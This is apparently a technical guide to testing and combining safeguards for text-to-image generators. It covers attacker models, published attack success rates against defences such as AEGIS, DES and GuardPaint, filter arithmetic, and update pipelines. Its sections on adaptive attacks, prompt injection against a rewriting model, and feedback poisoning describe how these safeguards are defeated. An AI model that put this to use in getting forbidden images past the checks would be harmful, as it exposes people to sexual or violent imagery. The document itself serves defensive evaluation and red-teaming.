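| Safety | Avoidance rate from two judges, at least one of them not used in training or selection | Share of images flagged | Share of images flagged |
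| Refusals | Share refused | Share refused | Share refused |
| Fidelity | CLIP score against the permitted part of the request, for successful images only | Share whose meaning changed | Share whose meaning changed; LPIPS and FID against the unprotected images |
| Human check | 200 images, half flagged and half not | 200 pairs of images, with and without the safeguard | 100 pairs of images |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval, calculated by prompt | 95% interval, calculated by prompt | 95% interval, calculated by prompt |

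The unsafe set should include both prompts that name the concept and prompts that only imply it, with separate results for each. The harmless sets need to be fairly large because disturbance rates are low. A tester needs about 750 prompts to measure a 2% disturbance rate to within one percentage point.

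## Testing the safeguard against deliberate attempts to defeat it

The prompts in the reporting template are fixed, but someone who wants a forbidden picture will change a prompt that fails and try again. To find out how well a safeguard withstands this, the operator needs testers or a program to do the same.

### What the attacker knows and can do

An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker, and the most important part of that description is what they know.

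| The attacker knows | The attacker can | Who this might be |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the system | Submit prompts that worked elsewhere | A user who copies prompts from a forum |
| The outputs | See each picture or refusal and change the prompt in response | Any persistent user of a hosted service |
| The learned instruction | Also predict how the rewriter will treat a prompt, and practise on a copy | Anyone who obtains the text |
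| The model itself | Also inspect its weights and internal signals, and test in private without limit | Anyone who downloads an open model, or an insider |

An attack is *white-box* if the attacker can see inside the model and *black-box* if they can't. The operator of a rewriter should assume that attackers know its instruction. Ni and colleagues published theirs, and the wording of an unpublished one may leak. A safeguard that depends on secrecy could fail once the text is public.

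The number of tries also matters, and so does when the attacker chooses the prompts. A fixed test uses a list of prompts written in advance, often a published one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Fixed tests take little work and let researchers compare systems on the same prompts, but they can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

### How fixed prompts can flatter a defence

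A defence does well on a fixed set of test prompts if its developers trained it on similar ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AEGIS*, using 89 prompts that look harmless as text but tend to produce nudity. ESD, the weight-editing method, failed on 79.8% of them, and on none after the researchers retrained it with prompts of the same kind. The failure rate of AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder, fell from 17% to zero after similar retraining.

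Those zeros are poor evidence about an attacker who uses a different method. So is the 3% failure rate on these prompts for AEGIS, the researchers' own defence, because they had set it up with 60 other prompts produced by the same procedure. They checked that the two groups didn't overlap, but prompts from one procedure resemble each other. The results for AEGIS on other kinds of attack are better evidence.

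A rewriter can also score too well on published prompt sets that it never trained on. Many of the prompts in these sets are strings of garbled words that researchers tuned to a particular text encoder, and paraphrasing them removes the exact wording the attack depends on. An attacker who knows about the rewriter would look for prompts that still work after rewriting, but sets built without a rewriter weren't designed to include them. VALOR's scores of 91% to 99% safe images on garbled prompts may therefore overstate its protection against a determined user.

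### Adaptive tests of three defences

Jing and colleagues tested PromptSafe, the soft prompt with a gate, on 200 fixed attack prompts from two published methods. The share of unsafe images fell from 13.75% to 1.25% for one method and from 8.40% to 0.42% for the other. They also tested it against two white-box attacks.

| Attack on PromptSafe | Unsafe images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 26.10 |
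| Interfering with the training of the vectors | 9.13% | 26.16 |
| Altering the embedding that the gate reads | 11.00% | 24.59 |

The second attack did more damage because it weakened the vectors for malicious prompts and strengthened them for harmless ones. The gate's accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99.1% to 69.6%. Its average risk score for them fell from 0.99 to 0.59, so the vectors acted at little more than half strength. For harmless prompts, the average risk score rose from 0.07 to 0.34, which probably explains the lower CLIP score.

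Both attackers changed numbers inside the system instead of typing prompts. A user of a hosted service can't do this, and anyone with that much access could simply remove the vectors. The tests show that the gate is a weak point, but not whether typed prompts could fool it as badly.

AEGIS acts on *attention heads*, the small units in the generator's attention layers. It selects the roughly 10% of heads that respond most distinctively to a forbidden concept. At each denoising step, it compares a head's output $v$ with the output $a$ that the same head gives for a plain description of the concept, and pushes the two apart:

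$$v' = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\|v\|\,\frac{a}{\|a\|}, \qquad \omega = \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\bigl(0,\ \tfrac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

For nudity, Huang and colleagues set $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=0.01$. The push reaches full strength at a cosine similarity of only 0.01, so in practice the gate is close to an on-off switch. At full strength, the push is six times as long as the head's output.

Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that knew how the defence worked and could alter a few of the prompt's embeddings to reduce the selected heads' response. The response fell, but attack success stayed near zero at every setting. The further the attacker went to avoid the defence, the further the prompt drifted from its original meaning. Huang and colleagues conclude that the selected heads carry the forbidden content. However, their attack targeted the heads and was not directly rewarded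 for producing an unsafe picture, so its failure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

DES, short for Distorting Embedding Space, retrains the text encoder. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, presented it at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each unsafe prompt in the training set, the method finds the safe prompt with the least similar embedding, $s^*$. It then subtracts the direction of the embedding $n$ for "nudity" to get a target:

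$$t = s^* - \lambda\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

Training moves the unsafe prompt's embedding towards $t$ and keeps the embeddings of safe prompts near their original positions. It also moves the embedding of "nudity" towards that of the empty prompt, so an attacker who extracts that embedding gets nothing useful. Training takes 90 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Ahn and Jung tested DES and other safeguards on four published sets of attack prompts, then with four white-box attacks.

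| Safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Published sets, average | White-box attacks, average | Worst white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 75.7% | 98.1% |
| ESD | 15.4% | 28.3% | 60.6% |
| GLoCE | 2.9% | 22.4% | 64.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| DES | 0.5% | 6.5% | 18.3% |

A fixed test can miss serious weaknesses. GLoCE, another method for removing concepts, did nearly as well as AdvUnlearn on the fixed test (first column), but one attack defeated GLoCE on almost two-thirds of prompts.

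Two of the attacks appear in both the fixed and white-box tests. Against DES, giving the attacker access to the model raised the success rate of one from 0.40% to 1.82% and lowered the other's from 0.93% to zero. Almost all of the increase in the average success rate came from the two attacks missing from the fixed test. A tester therefore needs several different kinds of attack, as well as adaptive versions of the familiar ones. The worst result also matters more than the average, because an attacker will use whichever attack works.

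### Results on newer generators

All the adaptive results above appear to come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. There is less evidence on newer generators, and it is less favourable. Huang and colleagues repeated the fixed tests of AEGIS on FLUX.1, a flow-matching generator from 2024. The table gives attack success rates for nudity.

| Kind of prompt | SD 1.4, no defence | SD 1.4, AEGIS | FLUX.1, no defence | FLUX.1, AEGIS |
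|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (I2P) | 45% | 2% | 37.0% | 13.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 1% | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 9% | 86.3% | 47.8% |
| Harmless-looking | 98% | 3% | 85.4% | 39.7% |

AEGIS still helped on FLUX.1, but it no longer came close to stopping the attacks. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the protected versions may have been tested on fewer prompts. All but one of their nudity results on FLUX.1 are multiples of 1/67, which suggests a set of 67 prompts, while some of the unprotected results fit sets of 95 and 89. With only 67 images, a result near 40% could also be off by about 12 points either way.

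Ahn and Jung report in their abstract an attack success rate of 9.47% for DES on FLUX.1. The rate averages 8.86% across the four fixed prompt sets in their main results, compared with 56.38% without a defence.

Huang and colleagues also tested DES on FLUX.1 and found almost no protection. Attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with MMA-Diffusion prompts, where Ahn and Jung had reported 6.6%, and 86.6% of the time with Ring-A-Bell prompts, where they had reported 11.2%. Harder prompts or a stricter judge can't easily explain the gap, because the two papers' results for the unprotected generator are within three points of each other on both sets. FLUX.1 has more than one text encoder, and DES has to retrain each of them, so a retest that retrained only one might find little effect. Neither paper resolves the discrepancy, so an operator should treat the 9.47% as unconfirmed and measure the rate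 on their own system.

Even without a safeguard, attack success rates vary between papers, so they are useful only for comparisons within one paper. *GuardPaint* (2026) describes a safeguard that inspects early denoising steps and repaints unsafe areas. It reports that MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded only 4.25% of the time on an unprotected FLUX.1, about a ninth of the rate in the table. The safeguard reduced this to 2.44%, and reduced another attack's rate from 8.25% to 6.99%.

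Generators that take just a few denoising steps are even harder to protect. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, ran 1,000 sexual prompts through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster version, Turbo. Nudity appeared in 24.3% of the original's images and 32.3% of Turbo's. With ESD, the shares were 8.2% and 15.0%.

They then built DICE, a method of removing concepts for fast generators. On the same 1,000 prompts, it left between 3.2% and 5.3% of images unsafe, depending on the generator. A white-box attack that tailored each prompt to the model succeeded between 26.5% and 50.0% of the time. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the attack started from different prompts, but the gap is large enough to matter.

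### The effect of repeated tries

Most of these rates count one image per prompt, but a user can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p=0.05$, twenty attempts give $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
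| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.25% | 1% | 5% | 22% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If 5% of prompts always defeat the safeguard and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 5%, but repeating a prompt gains nothing. The chance that a randomly chosen prompt succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is therefore also 5%. Most systems fall between this case and full independence.

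Ziv and Sharif generated five images from every prompt, each with a different random seed. With DICE on the fast generator FLUX Schnell, 4.56% of single images were unsafe, and 17.0% of prompts gave at least one unsafe image in five. If each image's chance of being unsafe were independent of the others, 20.8% of prompts would have done so. Without a defence, 23.5% of single images were unsafe, and 51.9% of prompts gave at least one unsafe image in five, far below the 73.8% expected under independence.

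If the success rates of individual prompts follow a beta distribution, a standard model for rates that vary, a rough projection from the DICE results gives about 37% success after 20 images per prompt. The formula for independent attempts gives 61%.

Both projections assume that the attacker keeps repeating the same prompt. Attackers can also learn from past attempts, which raises their chance of success on later ones. If that chance started at 5% and rose by one percentage point after every failure, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 96%, so the 64% figure is not an upper limit.

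### Weaknesses of a rewriter

Unlike soft prompts and safety guidance, a rewriter is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which a language model follows text it should edit as if it were a command. The rewriter receives the learned instruction and the user's prompt together as text. If it treats part of the prompt as a new command, it may stop following the learned instruction altogether, however carefully the developer improved it.

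In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found that models that read both text and images are less likely to obey hostile commands shown as images of text. Their defence therefore converts all untrusted text into images before the model receives it. This consistently reduced the success of attacks across ten models and two benchmarks, even when the attacks were adaptive or came from human testers. The defence might suit an image rewriter, but further training on instructions shown as images weakened the effect, so a developer who fine-tunes the rewriter should test the defence again.

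A simpler precaution is to have a separate checker read only the rewritten prompt. Commands in the user's original text then can't reach the checker unless the rewriter copies them. The developer should also count how often the rewriter fails to do its task and returns something other than an edited prompt, such as an answer to the user.

ORES gives attackers another opening because it uses their original prompt for the first steps before switching to the rewritten one. This may be harmless for everyday concepts and cooperative users, but an operator who expects attacks should use the rewritten prompt from the first step, or at least test both settings.

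An instruction that a model has revised to fix past failures may miss new kinds of attack. The developer can measure this by leaving out one kind of attack at a time. With four kinds, the loop revises the instruction using three and the developer tests the result on the fourth, repeating the process until each kind has been left out once. If attacks succeed 3% of the time for the familiar kinds and 25% for the missing one, the revisions have mostly tailored the instruction to particular attacks.

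Using a strong language model to rewrite prompts doesn't remove the problem. According to *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026), rewriting by GPT-5.4 reduced the share of unsafe prompts from 100% to 42.7% for direct requests, but the reduction was much smaller for a less direct kind. GPT-5.4 had instructions to preserve the visual content in that test, so instructions written for safety might work better.

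### A test protocol and a criterion for release

The protocol below is for a hosted service with a rewriter. The numbers are starting points that follow from the arithmetic above.

1. Before testing, the operator writes down the forbidden concepts, what the attacker knows and the number of tries, and stops changing the safeguard.
2. Testers run published attack prompts through the generator with and without the safeguard. A poor result is enough to reject a version, but a good one only qualifies it for the next step.
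3. People who didn't build the safeguard receive the learned instruction and 300 requests for forbidden images that the developers haven't seen. They get 20 tries at each request, see every output and may change the prompt each time. An automated attacker works through the same requests separately.
4. The requests cover several kinds of attack, including at least one that the developers left out of training.
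5. Reviewers confirm every apparent success, and inspect a sample of the images that the automatic judge passed.

The result to report is the share of requests that produced a forbidden image within 20 attempts. Counting whole requests avoids assuming that the attempts at each request are independent of one another.

Suppose the operator will accept attacks succeeding on at most 5% of requests. With 300 requests, the safeguard passes if no more than 8 succeed, because the upper 95% confidence limit is then about 4.8%. If none succeed, the limit is about 1%. The operator should apply the criterion separately to human and automated attackers, and examine each kind of attack separately, so that good results on three kinds can't hide a failure on the fourth. The same version of the safeguard must also stay within the limits on damage to harmless requests.

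If tries were independent, meeting this standard would require attacks to succeed on no more than about 0.26% of tries. DES, AEGIS, GuardPaint and DICE would all fail it on the newer generators. Even without repeated tries, each let through more than 5% of prompts in at least one set of attacks on those generators.

For some content, a 5% limit is far too high. A single realistic sexual image of an identifiable person can do serious harm, so one confirmed success in getting such an image should block release until the developers have fixed the cause and tested again with new requests. Testers should never try to produce sexual images of children. They can test whether the safeguard blocks requests for them using text alone, with the generator switched off.

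## Combining learned guidance with filters and keeping it up to date

None of the defences tested on the newer generators would meet that release criterion on its own. An operator therefore needs filters as well as the learned guidance, and a way to update both as new attacks appear.

### Where the filters go

The system should check the prompt before generating an image, because checking takes far less computation. It should check the rewritten prompt as well as the original.

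A check on the half-formed image can catch harmless-looking prompts like "Japanese body" and save the remaining denoising steps, but the image still lacks fine detail at that stage. Only the check on the finished image covers exactly what the user will receive, including any writing in it, which can itself be harmful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a bioweapons expert found a few of the model's infographics accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances.

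In OpenAI's own system, text classifiers first refuse some requests. A model that reads text and images then checks everything that goes into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also describes a joint check of uploaded pictures and prompts to catch malicious edits. Neither card mentions a check during denoising.

Google's descriptions emphasize training data more. The *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes removing unsafe images and captions before training. For the later Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind lists data filtering, adversarial testing and an invisible watermark, which helps people identify generated images but doesn't prevent harmful ones. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* also mentions "advanced production filters", though for a model that edits video.

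### When to block, rewrite or regenerate

The right response depends on what the checks find and on how much of the request the operator can still fulfil.

| What the checks find | Response |
|---|---|
| Creating the image would itself be harmful | Block before the first denoising step |
| The forbidden concept is the point of the request | Refuse and tell the user why |
| The prompt has a forbidden part and a permitted part | Rewrite, then check the new prompt and the image |
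| The prompt looks harmless but the image fails | Revise and regenerate once or twice, then refuse |
| The prompt filter is only slightly suspicious | Generate as asked, with a stricter image check |

In OpenAI's results for Images 2.5, the balance between safe generation and filtering varied widely by subject. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the larger of its two models made a safe picture for 87.7% of the hate prompts, and the filters blocked 11.9%. For sexual prompts, the model made a safe picture for 10.4%, and the filters blocked 89.1%. Across all categories, 1.09% of prompts led to an unsafe image that passed every filter.

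Rewriting prompts also limits the damage when a filter fails. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares Google's Nano Banana Pro, which quietly rewrites prompts to make them safer, with Seedream 4.5, which either blocks a request or draws it. On one benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's, and the images that got past Seedream's filters tended to be highly toxic. The two products differ in many other ways, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap.

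### How often two filters miss the same image

Suppose one filter misses a share $a$ of forbidden images and another misses a share $b$. If their errors are independent, they both miss $ab$. If they fail on the same images as far as possible, they both miss the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Two filters that each miss 10% therefore miss 1% together in the first case and 10% in the second. In between, with a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the share is

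$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the two filters miss 3.7% together, nearly four times the figure for independent errors.

The Images 2.0 card contains enough data to test this on a real product. OpenAI tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In thinking mode, the system reasons about a request first and tries to turn a harmful one into a safe one.

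| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed by the image filter | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Missed by the prompt filter | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, as measured | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Unsafe images left after filtering | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two filters overlapped only slightly more than independent filters would, probably because one checks text and the other checks images. Two image classifiers trained on the same data would probably overlap much more.

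The last row matters more for learned guidance because thinking mode is the closest thing here to a rewriter. It reduced unsafe images before filtering by about 70%, but the filters missed a much larger share of what remained, so the final rates were almost equal. If the filters had still missed only 3.9%, the final rate would have been about 0.26%. Thinking mode presumably removed the obvious cases, which the filters would have caught anyway. An operator therefore can't predict the result by multiplying a rewriter's failure rate by a filter's miss rate, and has to test the two together. Thinking mode still helped users, because more of them received a safe picture instead of a refusal.

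### Why most alarms are false

If a share $p$ of requests is forbidden, and a filter flags a share $s$ of the forbidden requests and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the number of false alarms per true alarm is

$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{s\,p}$$

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden and a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are forbidden, and the filter flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Even if it catches every forbidden request, it raises about ten false alarms for each correct flag. If it misses 10% of the forbidden requests, the ratio is about 11 to 1.

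According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), people create about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. At that scale, a false-alarm rate of 1% would spoil roughly 40 million requests a week.

Extra filters block more harmless requests if each can block a request alone. Five independent filters with 1% false alarms would together stop 4.9% of harmless requests. An operator could instead use two filters and block only when both raise an alarm, which would cut false alarms to 0.01% if their errors were independent. But if each filter missed 10% of forbidden images, the pair would miss 19%. It would be better to let a weak alarm trigger something that barely inconveniences the user, such as a slower second check, and to refuse only on strong evidence.

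The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect of letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to filtering prompts and outputs. The tests used conversations from outside testers who had tried to get past the safeguards. With the filters alone, 4.5% of results were unsafe, and the system refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, 2.9% of results were unsafe, but the system refused 14.4% of permitted requests.

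### How InGuard combines checks with correction

*InGuard* sorts requests into three groups and treats each differently. Its first component is a small classifier that averages the generator's own text embeddings over all the tokens and grades the prompt for pornography, gore and protected characters. Because the generator already encodes the prompt, the classifier needs only 6 to 16 million parameters, while the separate text classifier it was compared with has 282 million.

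The system blocks the highest grades of pornography and gore, sends intermediate ones for correction, and lets the rest through unchanged. A protected character alone never causes a block at this stage. Ordinary swimwear falls below the threshold for correction, so a prompt for people in swimsuits would normally pass. The gore scale is less intuitive, because a dark atmosphere alone ranks above stabbing without blood. Someone who asks for a gloomy crime-novel cover may therefore get a corrected version.

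The second component, SAGE, makes the correction. It starts from 34 terms for forbidden content, in English and Chinese, and selects those relevant to the prompt. With their embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$, the projection

$$P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top$$

picks out the part of any embedding that lies along the forbidden directions. For each token $i$, SAGE replaces that token, encodes the prompt again to get $p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how much lies outside those directions:

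$$d_i = \|(I-P_C)\,p_{\setminus i}\|, \qquad r_i = \frac{d_i}{\text{mean of the other } d_j}$$

For "Elsa skating on a frozen lake", removing "Elsa" should leave a prompt with little connection to the protected character, so that token gets a high $r_i$. SAGE then mixes the token's original embedding $p_i$ with a cleaned version $\hat p_i$:

$$\tilde p_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat p_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - 1 - \alpha}{\tau}\right)$$

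Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\alpha$ sets the threshold, and $\tau$ sets the steepness, which can differ above and below the threshold. For example, if $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=0.05$, a token at $r_i=1.2$ would be 88% replaced and one at 0.95 would be 5% replaced. Encoding the prompt again for every token adds computation, and longer prompts need more of it.

The third component checks the preview of the clean latent at or slightly before the halfway point and stops the run if it finds forbidden content. Its accuracy score was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of a classifier run on the finished image.

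The complete InGuard system's main advantage over conventional outer filters is that it disturbs fewer harmless requests. Across five recent generators, it disturbed 2.6% to 4.5% of them, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the outer filters, a reduction of 57.5% to 73.5% depending on the generator. Safety rates were similar, at 97.9% to 98.8% for the complete system and 97.0% to 98.8% for the outer filters.

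Blocking accounts for much of the safety rate, which counts a refusal as safe. SAGE alone made 30% to 68% of the unsafe images safe, depending on the generator. On HunyuanImage-2.1, where SAGE did worst, the system had to block or stop about 70% of the unsafe requests flagged for correction. The prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe image anyway. Many of these had prompts labelled risky, so the disturbance rate doesn't count them.

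InGuard can also recognise only one protected character per prompt, so a picture of Elsa with SpongeBob may be corrected for only one of them. Its developers list resistance to adversarial rewriting as future work.

### Stopping a run early

InGuard's third component needs a large image classifier. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses signals that the generator already produces. Classifier-free guidance runs the generator twice, with and without the prompt. The paper's method, CSTI, computes the difference between the two runs' internal activations at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. It summarises each channel of the difference by its average and its typical size, and a simple linear classifier turns the summary into a risk score $s$.

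To set the threshold, the developers compare $s$ with the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of harmless prompts:

$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \ge s}{n+1}$$

The system stops the run if $p_{\text{safe}}$ is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate. With $n$ harmless prompts, $p_{\text{safe}}$ can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 prompts, more than the 200 that Li and colleagues used.

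At a false-alarm rate of 5%, CSTI caught 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts on each of five generators, averaged over nudity and violence. Stopping at step 15 cut the time for those prompts by 61% to 72%, for example from 62 seconds to 23 on Z-Image.

The 5% rate is useful for comparing methods but far too high for blocking ordinary requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden, CSTI would stop about 53 harmless runs for each forbidden one, and nearly all the time it saved would come from stopping pictures that users should have received. CSTI has more difficulty with harmless prompts near the boundary. On the OVERT benchmark, it stopped 5.3% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, even after adaptation with similar prompts.

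Each generator and each forbidden concept also needs its own detector. Seven independent detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together stop about 30% of harmless requests. The method needs predictions made with and without the prompt, which many fast generators don't produce. An operator could use the method to decide which runs to check more closely.

### Repairing the picture instead of stopping

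*GuardPaint* tries to save the image. Near the end of denoising, an auditing model looks for nudity and violence and marks the affected area. A second model paints five possible replacements for that area. The auditor scores each one, and the system chooses the replacement with the highest value of

$$u = \max(0,\ S - S_0 - 0.01)\cdot B$$

provided it also passes minimum standards for quality and faithfulness to the prompt. Here $S$ is the safety score after the repair, $S_0$ the score before it, and $B$ the auditor's confidence that the forbidden content has gone.

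With the defence, one attack's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 8.25% to 1.94%, and another's fell from 7.00% to 1.79%. The figures without the defence come from an earlier benchmark, so differences in setup may account for some of the improvement.

Repairs are slow, adding about 7 to 8 seconds per audited step on older generators and about 20 on FLUX.1. With the recommended two audited steps, a picture that needs repair at both takes about 15 extra seconds on older generators and 40 on FLUX.1. A harmless picture needs only the auditor's quick inspection.

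The auditor missed 22% of nude images in a separate test, and GuardPaint never repairs an image the auditor misses. If the auditor flags an image and no replacement passes, the system continues with the original. An operator should make the system refuse in that case and check the finished picture with a different classifier.

### Turning failures into training examples

Attackers keep looking for new wording, so all these components need updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a self-updating filter that the security company Sangfor has run in production since April 2026. The filter guards a language model and reads only text, so its success rates may not apply to images. An image service could still follow much the same procedure.

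An update begins when people confirm a new kind of failure and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. When the failure involves a new subject, the harmless examples cover it too. For gambling, they include requests for material that discourages it, so the filter can't succeed by blocking every mention of betting.

The current filter checks each new example eight times. The program keeps all the examples with wrong or uncertain results, plus a smaller number of easy ones. On the gambling test, leaving out the easy examples lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, from 98.6 to 90.1.

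An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Over two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

An image service should log the prompt, the rewrite, the random seed, the version of each component and every filter's score. A developer can then recreate the picture and find out which layer failed. If the rewriter left champagne in a wedding scene, the developer should add the case to the instruction's training examples. If the image filter passed a picture of a naked bather, the picture should go into that filter's training set. Each case also needs a similar but harmless example, such as a wedding with orange juice.

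Logs contain only the failures somebody noticed, and random checks can easily miss the rest. If 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden and the safeguards stop 99% of those, about 1 released image in 100,000 is forbidden, and a random sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Sangfor's system therefore looks for unfamiliar requests. It measures each request's average distance from its ten nearest training examples, selects the most distant requests, and sends clusters of 30 or more of them to human reviewers.

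Some changes need no training. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models apply a written policy that the developer supplies when using them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. These models classify text, so they could check prompts and rewrites.

### Keeping old fixes working

Sangfor's system trains each new version from the original base model, using the examples from every earlier update. The new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score for the first threat, harmful requests in classical Chinese, was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth.

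The 5-point limit applies only to the drop from the previous version, so six updates could each lose 5 points on the same old threat and still pass, for a total loss of 30 points. A fixed minimum score for every past threat would prevent this.

A filter can also have a good F1 score and still raise too many false alarms. The gambling filter that scored 98.6 wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless test cases. If 1 request in 1,000 were forbidden, that would mean about 15 false alarms for each correct one. The false-alarm rate therefore needs its own limit.

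In a post about *Nano Banana Pro* on Google's developer forum, a user complained that a tightened filter had blocked entire categories of clothing and made the tool useless for professional fashion work. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but it is a reason to test filters on harmless requests too. An image service's permanent test set should include swimwear catalogues, medical drawings and classical statues, as well as past attacks that the service now blocks.

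The operator should rerun the whole test set after changing any component, because the change can affect how well the others work even if they stay the same. In OpenAI's thinking mode, for example, the filters caught a smaller share of unsafe images when the step before them changed. The operator should also keep the previous version ready so that it can be restored immediately.

### Corrupted feedback and human approval

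Hostile users can try to corrupt what the system learns. Some may report harmless pictures of a politician as offensive, hoping that the service will stop drawing that politician. Others may appeal against correct refusals until the system treats a forbidden concept as acceptable. Small batches make these attacks easier. If attackers supply 2% of the logged cases, a random batch of 16 has a 28% chance of including at least one of theirs.

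Prompt injection can also corrupt a learned instruction, because the language model that revises it reads prompts written by users. A hostile prompt might include the sentence "nude statues are always permitted", and the model might copy it into the next version as a rule. The rule would then apply to everyone's requests.

Sangfor's developers require a person to confirm each new threat, partly to make the system harder to poison. Their main experiments don't include a poisoning attempt, so the strength of this protection is unknown. An image service can add other protections. When a user reports a case, the service's own reviewers should examine it and decide the label. The service should also limit how many cases one account can contribute, and keep user feedback out of the final test set so that attackers can't corrupt the training examples and the test together.

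A person should approve any change that allows something previously forbidden, adds a new forbidden concept, or alters the test set or its pass marks. The same applies to any change that affects sexual images of real people or the protection of children. An update that fails its tests twice should also go to a person, as it does at Sangfor. A program can safely revert to an approved version, or block a prompt for a day while someone investigates.

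The reviewer can compare the old and new wording of a learned instruction in a few minutes and reject a sentence about statues. A retrained classifier or soft prompt has no wording to compare, so its reviewer has to rely on test results and sample images.
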